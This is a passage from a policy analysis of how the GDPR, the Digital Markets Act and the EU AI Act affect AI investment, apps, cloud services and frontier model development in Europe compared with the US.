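| Jin, Leccese and colleagues, current version | 2014 to 2019 | Industries more and less exposed to data rules, in Europe and the US | Rounds with US investors and no EU ones down 19.2% |

The 2018 version has only about four months of data from after the law took effect. Its figure for deal size is especially unreliable because about a fifth of the deals lacked an amount or a funding type, and a few huge rounds can greatly change the average. The average European deal was about $22 million, while the median was only $1.42 million. Jia and colleagues found the effects most widespread among companies up to three years old. Their estimate that these companies might have lost between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs is too wide to be of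 much use.

They also compared ventures in health care and finance with other technology ventures and found no particular difference. American law already regulates data in those two industries, so if the burden of data rules explains the fall, one might expect the GDPR to put European companies at less of a disadvantage there. The result is slight evidence against that explanation, although the test is rough because the two categories are broad.

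The published version is stronger because it covers almost a year of the GDPR, according to INFORMS, which publishes the journal. Silicon Continent reports that deals involving companies up to three years old fell by 30.3% relative to the United States, and early-stage deals by 34%. European deals fell further relative to the rest of the world than relative to the United States, so an American boom can't be the whole explanation.

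American ventures are an imperfect control group because the GDPR affects them too. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and the GDPR leads investors to move ten of them from Europe to America. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but the ratio of European to American deals falls from 1 to 0.82 (90/110), so the comparison overstates the loss as 18%. The GDPR also protects people in the EU wherever the company is, so American startups with European users bear some of its costs, which makes the measured effect too small. We don't know which error is larger.

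ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, misstates a figure from the 2021 version. It writes that venture investment in European technology firms has fallen by 26% relative to the United States since the law's enactment, and in the next sentence puts the transatlantic gap at $1.21 trillion between 2015 and 2024. The 26% is a fall in the number of deals over less than a year, not in the amount of money invested, and the study can't show whether the fall lasted.

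### American investors in European startups

The June 2025 version, which covers 97,717 deals, gives some evidence that the effect weakened. It found that American investors led fewer European deals after May 2018. Deals by EU investors fell by 13% and the amounts invested by 4.5%, but neither change was statistically significant. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the NBER, the American economics institute that issued the paper, puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that the withdrawal eased over time. Jia and Wagman acknowledged funding from the Data Catalyst Institute, an American technology policy group.

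American investors didn't simply leave. They more often joined deals that a European investor led, presumably because a local partner understood the rules better. Jia and colleagues estimated that the probability of such joint deals rose by about 37%. (The NBER summary turns this into 37 percentage points, which is a different and much larger claim.)

The current version of the paper relies on a triple difference. If American investment in data-heavy European startups fell by 25% and American investment in other European startups fell by 10%, while both kinds held steady in the United States, the estimated effect of the GDPR would be a drop of roughly 15 points. Unlike the June comparison, this method removes the effect of anything that hit all European startups alike, such as a general loss of confidence in Europe. Something else that hit only data-heavy European industries in 2018 could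 still distort the result.

The 19.2% in the current version is also narrower than the June figures, because it covers only financing rounds that included American investors and no European ones. Such rounds can become rarer because Americans didn't invest or because a European investor joined them, and in the second case the startup still got its money. Jin and colleagues therefore emphasise who leads a deal. Americans became less likely to lead rounds or to invest alone, and lead investors tended to be closer to the startups they backed. A European company might therefore lose advice and contacts even if it raises the same amount. The 13% fall in American money that ITIF publicised in September 2025 comes from the superseded version.

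Europe's $20.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 was about 7% of the American total. If these estimates were right and permanent, and the GDPR had cut that investment by 26%, Europe would have had about $28 billion without the law, or about 10% of the American total. The harshest reading combines the 2018 version's 17.6% fewer deals with its 39.6% smaller ones, which means the law cut investment in half. Without it, Europe would have had $42 billion, or about 15%. Some effects could compound over the years as companies that never got started fail to produce founders and investors for the next ones, but this simple calculation suggests that most of the gap would still have other causes, including Europe's wider shortage of capital. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites, likewise considers it overly simplistic to blame the GDPR or the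 DMA for Europe's innovation gap.

### Apps that disappeared

A startup can fail to raise money and still launch a product, so the effect on products has to be measured separately. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and reports that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters (47.2%, according to ITIF, 2022).

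They then built an economic model to compare the app market in the long run with and without the GDPR. In the model, the law reduces both total app use and consumer surplus (the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it) by about a third.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the paper had no control group and lacked a key variable. They think it probably overestimates the exits, and that other changes in the Play Store may explain the fall better. The objection is serious because the GDPR applies to every app offered in the EU, wherever its developer is, so it is hard to find unaffected apps for comparison. Without that comparison, the evidence is mainly that the number of apps fell when the law took effect. The number would also have fallen if Google had removed spam or abandoned apps in the same months, or tightened its own technical rules. A purge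 would explain the exits better than the drop in new apps, since removing old apps doesn't by itself stop developers from making new ones, but tighter technical rules could explain both.

It is also unclear whether users missed the lost apps, because the exit figure counts an app with 12 users the same as one with 12 million. In the model, developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so when half as many launch, some of the missing ones would have been successful. If developers could predict success perfectly, only unsuccessful apps would be missing and the loss would be small.

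Silicon Continent reports that apps launched after the GDPR had about a quarter more users on average than earlier ones. Half as many apps with 1.25 times the users each would have about 63% of the former total. That is a fall of about 37%, close to the third that the model predicts. So even if the missing apps were less popular than average, they don't seem to have been worthless. But this calculation depends on the estimate that the GDPR halved entry, and the Oxford objection applies here too.

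Neither the count nor the model includes the benefit of privacy. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that European apps became less intrusive. If an app made money by selling users' locations and its developer withdrew it rather than ask for consent, the withdrawal is a loss to users in the model, even though legislators might consider it a success. To say whether consumers lost overall, we would need to know what they would pay for the extra privacy. A government that cares only about a lead in products may not mind leaving privacy out, but then it shouldn't describe the result as the law's total cost to consumers.

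### Foreign apps in the European charts

*Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* covers only the most successful apps in Apple's App Store. It tracks the top charts over 26 months from 2017 to 2019 for 27,745 pairs of countries, each pairing the country of a publisher's headquarters with a country where people downloaded its app. After May 2018, apps from outside the EU gained places in European charts and European apps lost them.

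*Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* concludes that the law reassured Europeans about foreign apps they would previously have distrusted. The shift towards foreign apps was stronger among free apps, in categories that require more data, and in the European countries where people care most about privacy. The paper found no evidence that European developers' apps did worse in other countries, as they should have if developers had been too busy with compliance to improve them. It also found no evidence that the GDPR changed the top apps' average age or the average size of their publishers, as it might have if it had driven out many small publishers.

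This is the clearest sign of a positive effect in the GDPR research, at least for trade. But the effect works against a European lead over other countries, because the companies that gained were foreign. If the explanation is right, a safety rule can help any company that has to follow it win customers, including a foreign competitor. The finding doesn't contradict the Play Store study, since a law could discourage thousands of obscure apps without changing the top hundred.

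### Website vendors and company data

Websites hire outside vendors for jobs such as placing advertisements and measuring audiences. These vendors handle visitors' data, so a website that uses many of them has more to explain and more that can go wrong. According to Silicon Continent's summary of a 2023 paper by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, websites reduced their use of vendors by 15% after the GDPR, and market concentration rose by 17% because websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors. Google and Facebook gained the most market share.

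The increase in concentration later faded, except in the category that mattered most to regulators. In a separate study, Peukert and co-authors found that vendors as a whole lost business but Google lost relatively less, so its share grew in markets such as advertising. Lawyers had expected a similar effect. *The European Union general data protection regulation*, a legal overview, explains that the law gives companies that deal directly with consumers a strategic advantage over third-party advertising firms.

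Some of the losses recorded on the web may partly reflect visits and sales that went uncounted. In an early version of related work, cited by Jia and colleagues, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver found that recorded page views fell by 7.5% and recorded sales and sign-ups by 12.5%. If a visitor refuses tracking, the website's software may not count the visit, even if the visitor read the page or bought something. The company loses information about its customers, but not necessarily the sale.

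According to Silicon Continent, Mert Demirer and co-authors found that two years after the GDPR, EU firms stored 26% less data than American firms and did 15% less computing. This implies that EU firms did about 15% more computing for each unit of data they stored (0.85/0.74). The researchers used an economic model to estimate that the law had made storing data 20% more expensive for EU firms.

The fall in stored data is partly what the legislators intended, since the GDPR requires companies to keep no more than they need. Deleting old records that nobody used would not harm a company, but the fall in computing suggests that at least some of the data had been useful. Because it covers computing, this study is the closest to AI, although ordinary business computing in 2020 was very different from training a large model.

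### Proposals to let developers train on personal data

Developers train large language models on huge quantities of text, some of which contains personal information. The GDPR requires them to have a legal ground for using that information, and they can hardly ask everyone mentioned for consent. They must also state a purpose for collecting data, yet they often can't say in advance what a general-purpose model will be for. Draghi complained in his 2024 report that the limits on storing and processing data stop European companies from building the large data sets that training requires.

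The GDPR doesn't forbid training on personal data without consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that developers could rely on legitimate interest instead in some cases. Many already do, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawyers have disputed the practice.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the matter in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* describes a new Article 88c that would make explicit that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems. The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would no longer count as personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person it concerns.

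National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first resisted both changes. In their compromise text of April 2026, they rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The law firm Noerr objected that the Council had moved the article's substance into a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage. The negotiating position that the Council agreed on 21 October restored the article as Article 88 bis. It kept the existing definition of personal data but, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), would add an article on when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, count as personal. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

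People disagree about what the new Article 88 bis would permit. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports criticism from the privacy group noyb, which says the article would presume that AI companies have an overriding interest. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls it "digital expropriation". According to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI*, developing an AI system would not by itself count as a legitimate interest, so a company would still have to explain why it needs the data, which alternatives it considered and how the training affects people. On that narrower reading, the change would remove a legal doubt but leave most compliance work in place.

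The Council would also drop the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed. It would instead apply the GDPR's ordinary rule, under which a person objects on grounds specific to their own situation and the company can continue if it shows compelling reasons.

None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Commission proposed the change in the name of competitiveness but did not carry out a full impact assessment, so there is little official evidence of how much it would help. Critics at noyb expect the largest platforms to benefit most, because they hold years of their users' posts and chats. Developers that train mainly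 on public web pages would also gain legal certainty, but the change wouldn't give them a similar archive of user data.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The investment and app data end in 2019, and Demirer's figures describe firms two years after the GDPR began, well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. None of these studies measured the law's effect on a frontier model. How well their findings apply to AI depends on whether the same mechanisms would operate among a handful of very large developers.

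The GDPR's effects on small companies probably carry over to small AI companies. The youngest ventures lost the most deals, and an AI startup that wants to sell a hiring tool or a medical assistant faces the same fixed costs, fines and legal doubt. A broad law on AI could therefore reduce the number of products built on frontier models and shrink a country's lead in adoption. It could also discourage a startup that would have challenged OpenAI in five years, though we can't count such companies.

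Frontier developers are few and rich, and investors offer them tens of billions of dollars despite the threat of a fine worth 4% of revenue. A 26% fall in deals, most of them small, is very weak evidence about whether Anthropic or Google would train a smaller model.

Investor caution could matter more, because it came partly from not knowing how regulators and courts would apply an untested law. Any new AI law would create the same uncertainty at first. American investors' withdrawal from European startups eased as people learned the rules, which suggests that part of the cost is temporary. But even a temporary cost matters more in frontier AI than in most industries, because a year or two of hesitation is longer than the American lead over China, which has averaged seven months.

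AI regulation could also favour incumbents. A hospital held responsible for the AI system it uses may prefer a model from a well-known supplier to one from a startup, just as websites kept Google and dropped smaller vendors after the GDPR. But the effect on a national lead depends on where the incumbents are. When the GDPR favoured Google and Facebook, American companies benefited. An American law with the same side effect would favour American companies at home, which might hurt competition between them without helping China.

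These estimates of the GDPR's effects don't include delays from waiting for approval, because companies could keep selling after 25 May 2018 without an official's permission. A licensing requirement would add those delays. It might also remove some of the uncertainty that troubled investors in 2018, because a company with a licence knows that it may sell its product, whereas a company under the GDPR often learns whether it complied only when a regulator investigates.

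## What the DMA shows about rules on dominant firms

The GDPR was hardest on young companies, but the DMA binds only seven dominant firms, known as gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. All but ByteDance have American parent companies, and several develop frontier models or supply the computing power for them. The DMA therefore offers a test of whether restraining dominant firms helps or harms a lead in AI, though its duties have applied for less than three years.

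### From designation to fine

The European Commission designates gatekeepers mainly by size. A company normally qualifies if it runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and has either had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. The Commission can also designate a service below these thresholds if it finds, after an investigation, that businesses depend on the service to reach their customers.

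Designation covers particular services, not everything a company does. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) lists 23 designated services, including Google Search, Android, WhatsApp and Apple's App Store. The DMA has no separate category for generative AI, but an AI feature inside a designated service must follow the rules for that service.

A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply. The interoperability duty, which matters most for AI, requires a company that runs a designated operating system to give other companies' products free access to the same hardware and software features as its own. The ban on self-preferencing stops Google from placing its own hotel or shopping results above a rival's. Gatekeepers also need a user's consent before they combine personal data from a designated service with data from their other services.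 The Commission has discussed this rule with gatekeepers in connection with training AI models, so it is the part of the DMA most likely to affect how companies develop models and not just how they sell them.

The Commission enforces the DMA mostly by negotiation. When a duty is complicated, the Commission can open specification proceedings, which end in a binding list of what the company has to build. When it suspects a breach, it can investigate and impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide annual revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in 2025. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €890 million, with €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for stopping app developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside the Play Store.

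Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400 billion, so the fine cost it slightly less than one day's sales. Further delay could cost it more. The Commission gave Google 60 days to change both practices, and Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) explains that it can charge up to 5% of a company's average daily revenue for each day of non-compliance after that. For Alphabet, that would be about $55 million a day. (IO+'s *Google ordered to pay €890M in EU antitrust ruling* (2026) gives the limit as 5% of total global turnover, which is 365 times too high.)

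The American government treats the DMA as a trade barrier. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed the DMA for "90% of the problems" in trade talks with the EU, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026).

### How long antitrust takes

American antitrust authorities have to prove in court that a company harmed competition in a particular market before a judge can order a remedy. The DMA forbids a list of practices in advance, so the Commission doesn't need to prove harm. In its 2026 report, the Commission argues that case-by-case enforcement would have cost more and taken much longer to achieve the same results. The main cases support the claim that it would have taken much longer.

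| Case | Start | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU antitrust: Google's shopping results | 2010 | Fine, 2017 | About 7 years |
| EU antitrust: Google's Android contracts | 2015 | Fine, 2018 | About 3 years |
| US antitrust: Google Search | October 2020 | Remedies, September 2025 | Almost 5 years |
| US antitrust: Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | December 2020 | Judgment for Meta, November 2025 | Almost 5 years |
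| DMA: Google's search results | March 2024 | Fine, July 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
| DMA: AI features on Android | January 2026 | Binding measures, July 2026 | Under 6 months |

The comparison slightly overstates the DMA's advantage. The Commission had already spent years arguing in the shopping case that self-preferencing was illegal, and legislators copied that principle into the DMA. Companies can also appeal DMA decisions, as Apple has done. Google's appeals in the Android antitrust case lasted until 2 July 2026, eight years after the fine. Even 28 months is a long time in AI, about four times the average American lead over China in model capability.

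The American search case began with contracts under which Google paid companies such as Apple and Samsung to make its search engine the default. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and the Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. By the time he decided on remedies, many people were asking chatbots their questions. He refused to order the sale and let Google keep paying for default placement. He observed that generative AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been in decades. He also saw that Google could repeat its old strategy in generative AI, so he banned exclusive contracts for Search and the Gemini app and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google appealed.

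The slowness of antitrust had one advantage here, because the judge could consider a technology that barely existed as a product when the case began. Legislators finished the DMA's list of duties in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. But in a slow case, the market can also change before the court rules. In the Meta case, Judge James Boasberg found that TikTok and YouTube now competed with Facebook and Instagram, so the government had not shown that Meta held a monopoly, even if it had held one when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp a decade earlier.

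### Challengers or champions

One theory holds that curbing dominant firms would bring more AI developers into the market. A new developer needs users, data and computing power, and gatekeepers control much of the access to them. For example, a company that owns a phone's operating system can let users start its own assistant with a spoken command but require them to open an app to use a rival's. The rival may then lose even if its assistant is better.

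Dominant firms may also have less reason to innovate. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the product partly replaces the monopolist's existing sales. Google seems to fit this account. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI first turned it into a popular chatbot. Google had more to lose because it earned most of its money from search ads.

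Historical evidence partly supports the theory. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) examines a 1956 settlement that forced the American telephone monopoly Bell to license its existing patents free of charge. Innovation by other companies rose for years afterwards, but only outside telephone equipment. Bell still kept competitors out of that market, so access to its patents helped them little there. By analogy, giving AI developers Google's data may achieve little if they still can't reach Google's users.

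The rival theory is that a country needs its dominant firms as national champions. The five American companies that hold most of the world's AI compute paid for much of it with profits from older businesses such as search, advertising and cloud services. They can support research for years before it earns anything. They also finance their challengers. Microsoft gave OpenAI money and computing power on a scale that few others would have matched at the time, and Amazon and Google have done the same for Anthropic. On this view, a rule that cuts these companies' profits also weakens the newcomers, while China's large firms continue unhindered. A company that must open every new feature to its competitors also gains less from inventing it.

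If training compute grows fivefold a year, the compute formula used earlier for compliance costs implies that a rule must cut the leader's training compute by about an eighth (1 − 5^(−1/12) = 12.6%) to shorten the American lead by one month. Fines worth a day's revenue would cut it by far less. Losing a large part of the income from search might cut it that much, so the argument is stronger against breaking up Google than against the DMA as the Commission has enforced it so far.

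China's example also complicates the argument, because its government carried out a long crackdown on its own internet companies. It fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion in 2021, and Alibaba still became a leading developer of open-weight models. We don't know how much further Alibaba would have got without the crackdown.

### What the Commission counted

In its first review of the DMA, published on 28 April 2026, the European Commission concluded that the law had made digital markets fairer and more open to competition and needed no amendment. The detailed evidence is in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which draws on company reports, a public consultation and outside studies.

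The best-known figures concern browsers. Apple and Google now have to show users a randomised list of browsers to choose from. Aloha, a small browser, reported a 250% surge in new users, and Opera reported 164% growth in new EU users on iPhones. Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. The Aloha and Opera figures count new users whether or not they stay, and a large percentage rise can be small relative to a browser's total users. If a browser with a million users went from gaining 10,000 a month to gaining 35,000, that would be a 250% rise, but the browser would still take more than two years to double in size. The Firefox figure is better evidence because it counts daily users, though it also comes from the company that benefits.

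The DMA has opened the iPhone to rival app stores, but its effect is hard to measure. Before the DMA, iPhone users could get ordinary apps only from Apple's App Store. At least five other stores have since opened, including one from Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. Epic reported that 65% of people who tried to install its store gave up partway, and that the share fell to 25% after Apple simplified the process in July 2025. The drop shows how much a gatekeeper can weaken a rule through the design of a few screens. However, Epic has fought Apple in court for years, so it is not a neutral source, and the European Commission admits that public data on how many people use these stores are hard to find.

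Few people have used their new right to move data between services. According to the staff document, "thousands" of users have done so, and about 40 outside companies have connected to the gatekeepers' systems. Consent screens have had a larger effect. At some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refuse to let the company combine their data, and in certain cases up to 90% refuse.

Results on interoperability have depended heavily on the company. Apple received 102 requests from developers between May and December 2025 for access to features of its devices. Its 2026 compliance report lists solutions for 22 requests. Microsoft released seven solutions. Alphabet had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had released nothing in response.

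Google's offer of search data also failed at first. The DMA requires Google to share data on what people search for and click on. Google created a data set for rival search engines to license, but the Commission found no meaningful uptake. Competitors complained about the price and said the way Google anonymized the data had removed much of its value. According to PPC Land, the Commission still puts Google's share of the EU search market above 90%.

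These numbers show that the DMA made gatekeepers change their products and that some competitors entered the market. They don't establish that users or European companies are better off overall, because the Commission was reviewing its own law, many figures came from parties with a stake in the result, and nobody compared the EU with a similar market without the DMA. The Commission also says some effects can't be observed yet.

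### Choice screens, prices and traffic

Independent research suggests that choice screens will have modest effects. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with American internet users. Making Google users choose a search engine raised the share using Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. Of the people paid to use Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Many people apparently stay with Google because they have never tried anything else, and seeing a list of search engines doesn't change that. The paper also estimates, from Microsoft's search records, that giving Bing access to Google's data would have a limited effect on market shares. A small search engine might gain more from the same data, because Bing is already large.

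Lower fees for app developers don't seem to have reduced prices much. In a study that Apple funded, the economic consultancy Analysis Group compared prices before and after Apple cut its commissions in the EU. Developers left prices unchanged or raised them for more than 90% of the products. This is bad for consumers in the short run, and it suits Apple's case against the DMA. But developers who keep the savings have more money for new products, which a study of prices over a few months can't detect.

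The changes to Google's search page helped some businesses and hurt others. Google removed some links to its own services to give comparison sites more prominence. Trade associations told the Commission that some retailers then lost 40–50% of their unpaid search traffic, and that small hotels' web traffic or direct sales fell by 20–30%. Some of those customers presumably went to comparison and booking sites, one of which, Booking.com, belongs to a gatekeeper. The associations chose which members' figures to report, so these are not averages for retailers or hotels. Still, they qualify the Commission's statement that the DMA imposes no compliance costs on smaller companies, because a hotel can lose bookings even if it has nothing to comply with.

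The largest cost estimates come from the industry. In a report funded by CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, Cennamo, Kretschmer and colleagues (2025) estimate that European service businesses could lose up to €114 billion in revenue. That figure is the top of a wide range, and the estimate depends heavily on how much less effective online services become when they can combine less personal data. It is a projection based on the researchers' assumptions rather than a measure of recorded losses.

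### AI features that reached Europe late

Companies have held back several AI products from the EU. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would withhold Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, saying the DMA's interoperability duties could force it to weaken the privacy and security of its devices. In 2025 it delayed the EU release of Live Translation, which translates conversations through its AirPods earphones, saying it needed more time to make sure that opening the feature to other companies' products wouldn't expose what people said.

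| Feature | US release | EU release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months |
| Google's AI Overviews | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |
| Google's AI Mode | May 2025 | October 2025 | 5 months |

Apple also withheld iPhone Mirroring, which lets people operate their phone from a Mac. It isn't an AI feature, but it shows that a delay can be much longer. Apple released it in the US in September 2024 and still hadn't released it in the EU a year later.

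The Commission has designated the iPhone's operating system under the DMA but not the Mac's, and Apple released Apple Intelligence on Macs in the EU in October 2024. This gives some support to Apple's claim that it withheld the features from iPhones there because of the DMA. At that time, however, the features worked only in English. French, German, Italian and Spanish versions arrived worldwide in the same update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones. An Irish iPhone user therefore waited five extra months, but a German who wanted to use the features in German would have waited until March 2025 even without the DMA.

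Apple's motives are harder to check. It has asked the EU to repeal the DMA, and withholding a popular feature puts pressure on legislators. But the engineering burden can be real even if Apple also has a strategic motive. In March 2025 the Commission ordered Apple to open nine iPhone features to other companies' connected devices, such as watches and earphones, and building secure access to features like these takes work.

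It is less clear why Google waited. AI Overviews puts an AI-written summary above the search results, and AI Mode answers like a chatbot. Both appear on a page covered by the ban on self-preferencing, and both raise questions about copyright and personal data. The dates alone don't show which law mattered most, or whether Google simply chose to start in its largest market.

All four delays postponed the use of AI in Europe, but none is evidence that a company developed its models more slowly. Apple and Google had already built the features and were selling them elsewhere, so Europeans lost some convenience and perhaps some productivity, while research in California could continue.

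A late launch can still affect development by reducing revenue. If Europe accounts for a quarter of a product's market and the product arrives there five months late, the company loses about 10% of its first year's sales (1/4 × 5/12). That could matter to a startup that needs the money to train its next model, but it matters much less to Apple or Google. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most dependent on AI sales, are not gatekeepers.

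### Rival assistants on Android

The Commission made its most important DMA decisions on AI so far on 16 July 2026, when it issued two sets of binding measures to Google. The first concerns Android, which 60% of mobile users in the EU use. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must give other companies' assistants and its own AI services equal access to Android features. Users will be able to wake a rival assistant with a spoken command and have it book a taxi through another app.

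The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that the decision covers 11 features. For five of them, such as operating other apps by imitating taps and typing, Google may require an assistant to have a certificate. Independent certifiers will issue certificates free of charge, and Google can't revoke them, though it can stop recognising a certifier. The other six features need no certificate. They include continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen contents, if the user consents.

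So a law that requires no approval for new products has produced a small licensing system, in which private certifiers decide which assistants may use the most powerful functions. The choice of which functions need certification is strange, because an app that can see the screen and hear the room all day seems at least as risky as one that can change a phone's settings. TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine* reports Google's warning that the measures could undermine users' privacy and security. The worry is reasonable, though Google has a commercial interest in raising it. The decision does let Google isolate apps from one another and ask the Commission to require certification for more features.

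Google must build most of this into Android 18 by 1 August 2027, but it has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their spoken commands at once. The underlying duty took effect in March 2024, so rivals will have waited almost three and a half years for the main changes, and there can be no data on their effect before then.

If the measures work, the first companies to benefit may not be European. ChatGPT already has a huge audience, and OpenAI could use the new access as soon as it becomes available. France's Mistral AI could use it too, but it would start with fewer users and much less money. As with the GDPR and foreign apps, a European rule might mostly shift business among foreign companies. If users moved from Gemini to ChatGPT, a different American company would earn the money, but the US lead would stay about the same. A Chinese assistant could presumably also apply,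 and if it became popular, China's share of use in Europe would grow.

The second set of measures is meant to fix the failed offer of search data. Google must share anonymised data on rankings, searches, clicks and views at a price set by a formula, and developers of chatbots that offer search can receive them. BTW Media reports that recipients may use the data only to develop and improve search services, and that Google has to finalise the data set by November 2026. Sharing starts in January 2027. The data could help a chatbot find better sources for its answers, but the restriction on use should prevent a developer from training a general-purpose model on them, so any benefit to frontier capability would be indirect.

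The Commission is still deciding how to treat AI inside Google Search. Google has proposed that AI Overviews and AI Mode follow the principles it is testing for ordinary results, and IO+ reports that talks continue. The Commission is also considering whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, a category the DMA already covers. It has used traditional antitrust law for other conduct. When Meta barred competing AI providers from reaching people through WhatsApp, the Commission opened a case and threatened to order access before it had finished investigating.

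### Cloud services

Companies that train or sell AI models usually rent computing power, in Europe often from Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft's Azure. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts their shares of the European cloud market at 30% and 25%. Neither service meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, so in November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate them anyway.

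The European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft in June 2026 that it was inclined to designate their cloud services, AWS and Azure, as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. These findings were preliminary and the companies could contest them, although the headline of The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) suggests a final decision. AI was part of the Commission's reasoning. TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人* reports that the Commission considers the two companies' AI tools and partners decisive when businesses choose a cloud provider, and that it found customers locked in by the high cost of switching. AWS replies that the European market is already competitive.

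The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* cites people familiar with the investigation who say the Commission plans to designate both cloud services in November 2026, although the date could slip. The companies would then have six months to comply, until about May 2027. By the same month, the Commission is due to finish a separate investigation into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services, since legislators wrote most of those duties with consumer platforms in mind.

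Rules on cloud services could affect AI development more directly than a choice screen or a late translation feature. If a European developer could move its work from Azure to a cheaper provider without rebuilding it, the same budget would pay for more training. But the developer would still be renting from a limited supply of chips, most of them American-owned, and easier switching would not add to that supply. It might even reduce the supply in Europe. Amazon and Microsoft spend billions on data centres expecting customers to stay for years, and they could build fewer there if customers could leave more easily.

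## The EU AI Act and other explanations for Europe's lag

The GDPR and the DMA affect AI companies as users of data or owners of platforms, but the AI Act regulates frontier models themselves. The Act has had little time to cause Europe's lag in AI, though critics often blame it. Its duties for frontier models began only in August 2025, and the European Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Older rules and problems unrelated to technology law have had longer to cause a lag.

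### What the Act asks of a frontier developer

A developer's duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training its model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer must document the model's design, training, data and energy use, and give these records on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

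Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those whose abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's S.B. 53. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent abilities or impact. The Commission says only a handful of companies develop models in this tier.

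That number could grow, because the threshold is fixed while the compute used to train frontier models is rising. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at today's frontier will be a twenty-fifth of the frontier level in two years. The Act therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes it out of date. If the Commission is slow to do so, the strictest duties will reach companies well behind the leaders.

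A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the 10^25 threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests, but the duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* apply unless the Commission agrees. The developer must test the model, including with adversarial tests, in which people try to make it do harmful things. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

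The EU's list of risks is longer than the American states' lists. CSIS notes that the state bills concentrate on weapons, serious crime, cyberattacks and, in most cases, loss of control over AI, while the EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A company that has prepared for California's law can reuse much of its work in Europe but still has more risks to assess there.

Most start-ups don't have these duties because they build on someone else's model. A company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, far more than an ordinary start-up can afford. The model rules are therefore much narrower than the GDPR, although a start-up that sells a hiring tool may face the Act's separate duties for high-risk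 uses.

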